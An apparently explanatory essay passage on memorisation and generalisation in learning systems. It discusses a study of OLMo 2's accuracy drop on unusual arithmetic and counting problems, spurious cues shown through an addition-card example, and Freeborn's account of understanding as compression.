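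The learner needs a rule for when to stop training the student. One option is to set aside about a tenth of the stored examples and stop when the student's error on them begins to rise. Another is to estimate the noise from how fast the student learns at first, because it learns faster when the examples are more predictable.

These simulations have as many examples as adjustable weights, which is where fitting noise usually harms a linear model most. Benign overfitting in linear models requires many more weights than examples. So the simulations show that moving every example into the general model can be harmful, not that it always is. The rule with its list of exceptions likewise stores particular cases separately, which keeps the rule short.

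### Stored patterns and spurious cues after a shift

Memorising examples doesn't ensure a correct answer on an input unlike any of them, and it may do harm if the learner applies a stored answer where it no longer fits. According to *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, when researchers change a well-known brainteaser so that the answer becomes obvious, language models often reply with the answer to the original version. The essay describes this as overfitting, though possibly benign.

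Li and colleagues looked for a broader effect by giving OLMo 2 ordinary problems and unusual versions of them. They rewrote arithmetic problems with longer numbers, decimals or base-2 notation, and asked the model to count rarer fruits in longer lists. When the model worked step by step, its accuracy fell from 82.0% on ordinary word problems to 25.6% on the unusual versions, from 89.8% to 39.3% on formulas, and from 43.1% to 19.2% on counting.

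To test whether memorisation caused the errors, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates for a token and checked how often each one followed the same preceding words in the training text. The token got a high score if the model's probabilities ranked the candidates in the same order as these frequencies. They computed similar scores for words in the question and words earlier in the answer. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5" times, and "appearing 5" was a common phrase in its training text. The immediately preceding words were the strongest of the three influences for up to 67% of the wrong tokens.

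This is suggestive but not strong evidence that memorisation harms a model after a shift. The score measures correlation with word frequencies and doesn't compare models trained with and without an example. Common continuations are also often correct. Long numbers and base-2 notation would make the problems harder even for a solver that had memorised nothing, so the fall in accuracy has more than one possible cause. Newer models are much better at arithmetic than this one, so we can infer little about them from the percentages.

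Short rules can fail after a distribution shift too. The essay cites work by Harshay Shah and colleagues as showing that simpler functions don't always generalise better. This can happen when a simple function relies on a spurious cue, one that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data.

Suppose someone prints the addition table on cards, one entry per card, with a number in the corner that equals the answer on 199 cards out of 200. "Copy the corner" is a short rule, say 50 bits. In a sample of 3,831 cards it fails on about 19, and listing these as exceptions takes about 300 bits. The spurious rule and its exceptions fit the sample perfectly in 350 bits, compared with 500 for the rule for addition. On new cards from the same printer, copying the corner is right 99.5% of the time, so the Occam bound holds. If the printer changes the corner numbers, it is right about one time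 in 113.

Memorising the 19 exceptions made this worse, because they were the only evidence against the cue, and storing them brought the training error to zero without changing the rule. More data would eventually help, since the list of exceptions grows with the sample while the rule for addition stays the same length. Addition becomes the shorter description at around 5,700 cards, and describing the full table with the cue and its exceptions takes about 1,060 bits. But if the corner number were always right in training, no amount of data from that printer would favour addition.

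One reply is that the compression worth having captures regularities that still hold after the shift. The account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) supports this reply. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn calls a pattern in data real if it has a description that is shorter than listing the data and predicts existing or future data clearly better than chance. A system that only memorises has no such description, so on this account it has no understanding of what produced the data. A system that predicts well across a wide range of conditions has a high degree of understanding.

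The corner numbers pass the test for a real pattern as long as the cards come from the same printer. The further requirement of success across many conditions counts against them. Freeborn thinks current networks often meet that requirement only in part, with skills spread over many fragments that each work locally. A fragment may be a true regularity within its own range and still lead to wrong answers outside it.

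Description length reflects how well a rule works under other conditions only if the data include examples from those conditions. Suppose the learner also gets 1,000 cards from a second printer, which puts random numbers in the corner. Copying the corner number gives the wrong answer on about 991 of them, and listing these exceptions takes about 6,830 bits. Addition has no exceptions for either printer, so it is now by far the shorter description. If the learner had only the first printer's cards, it would need to know already that corner numbers can be unreliable in order to choose addition.
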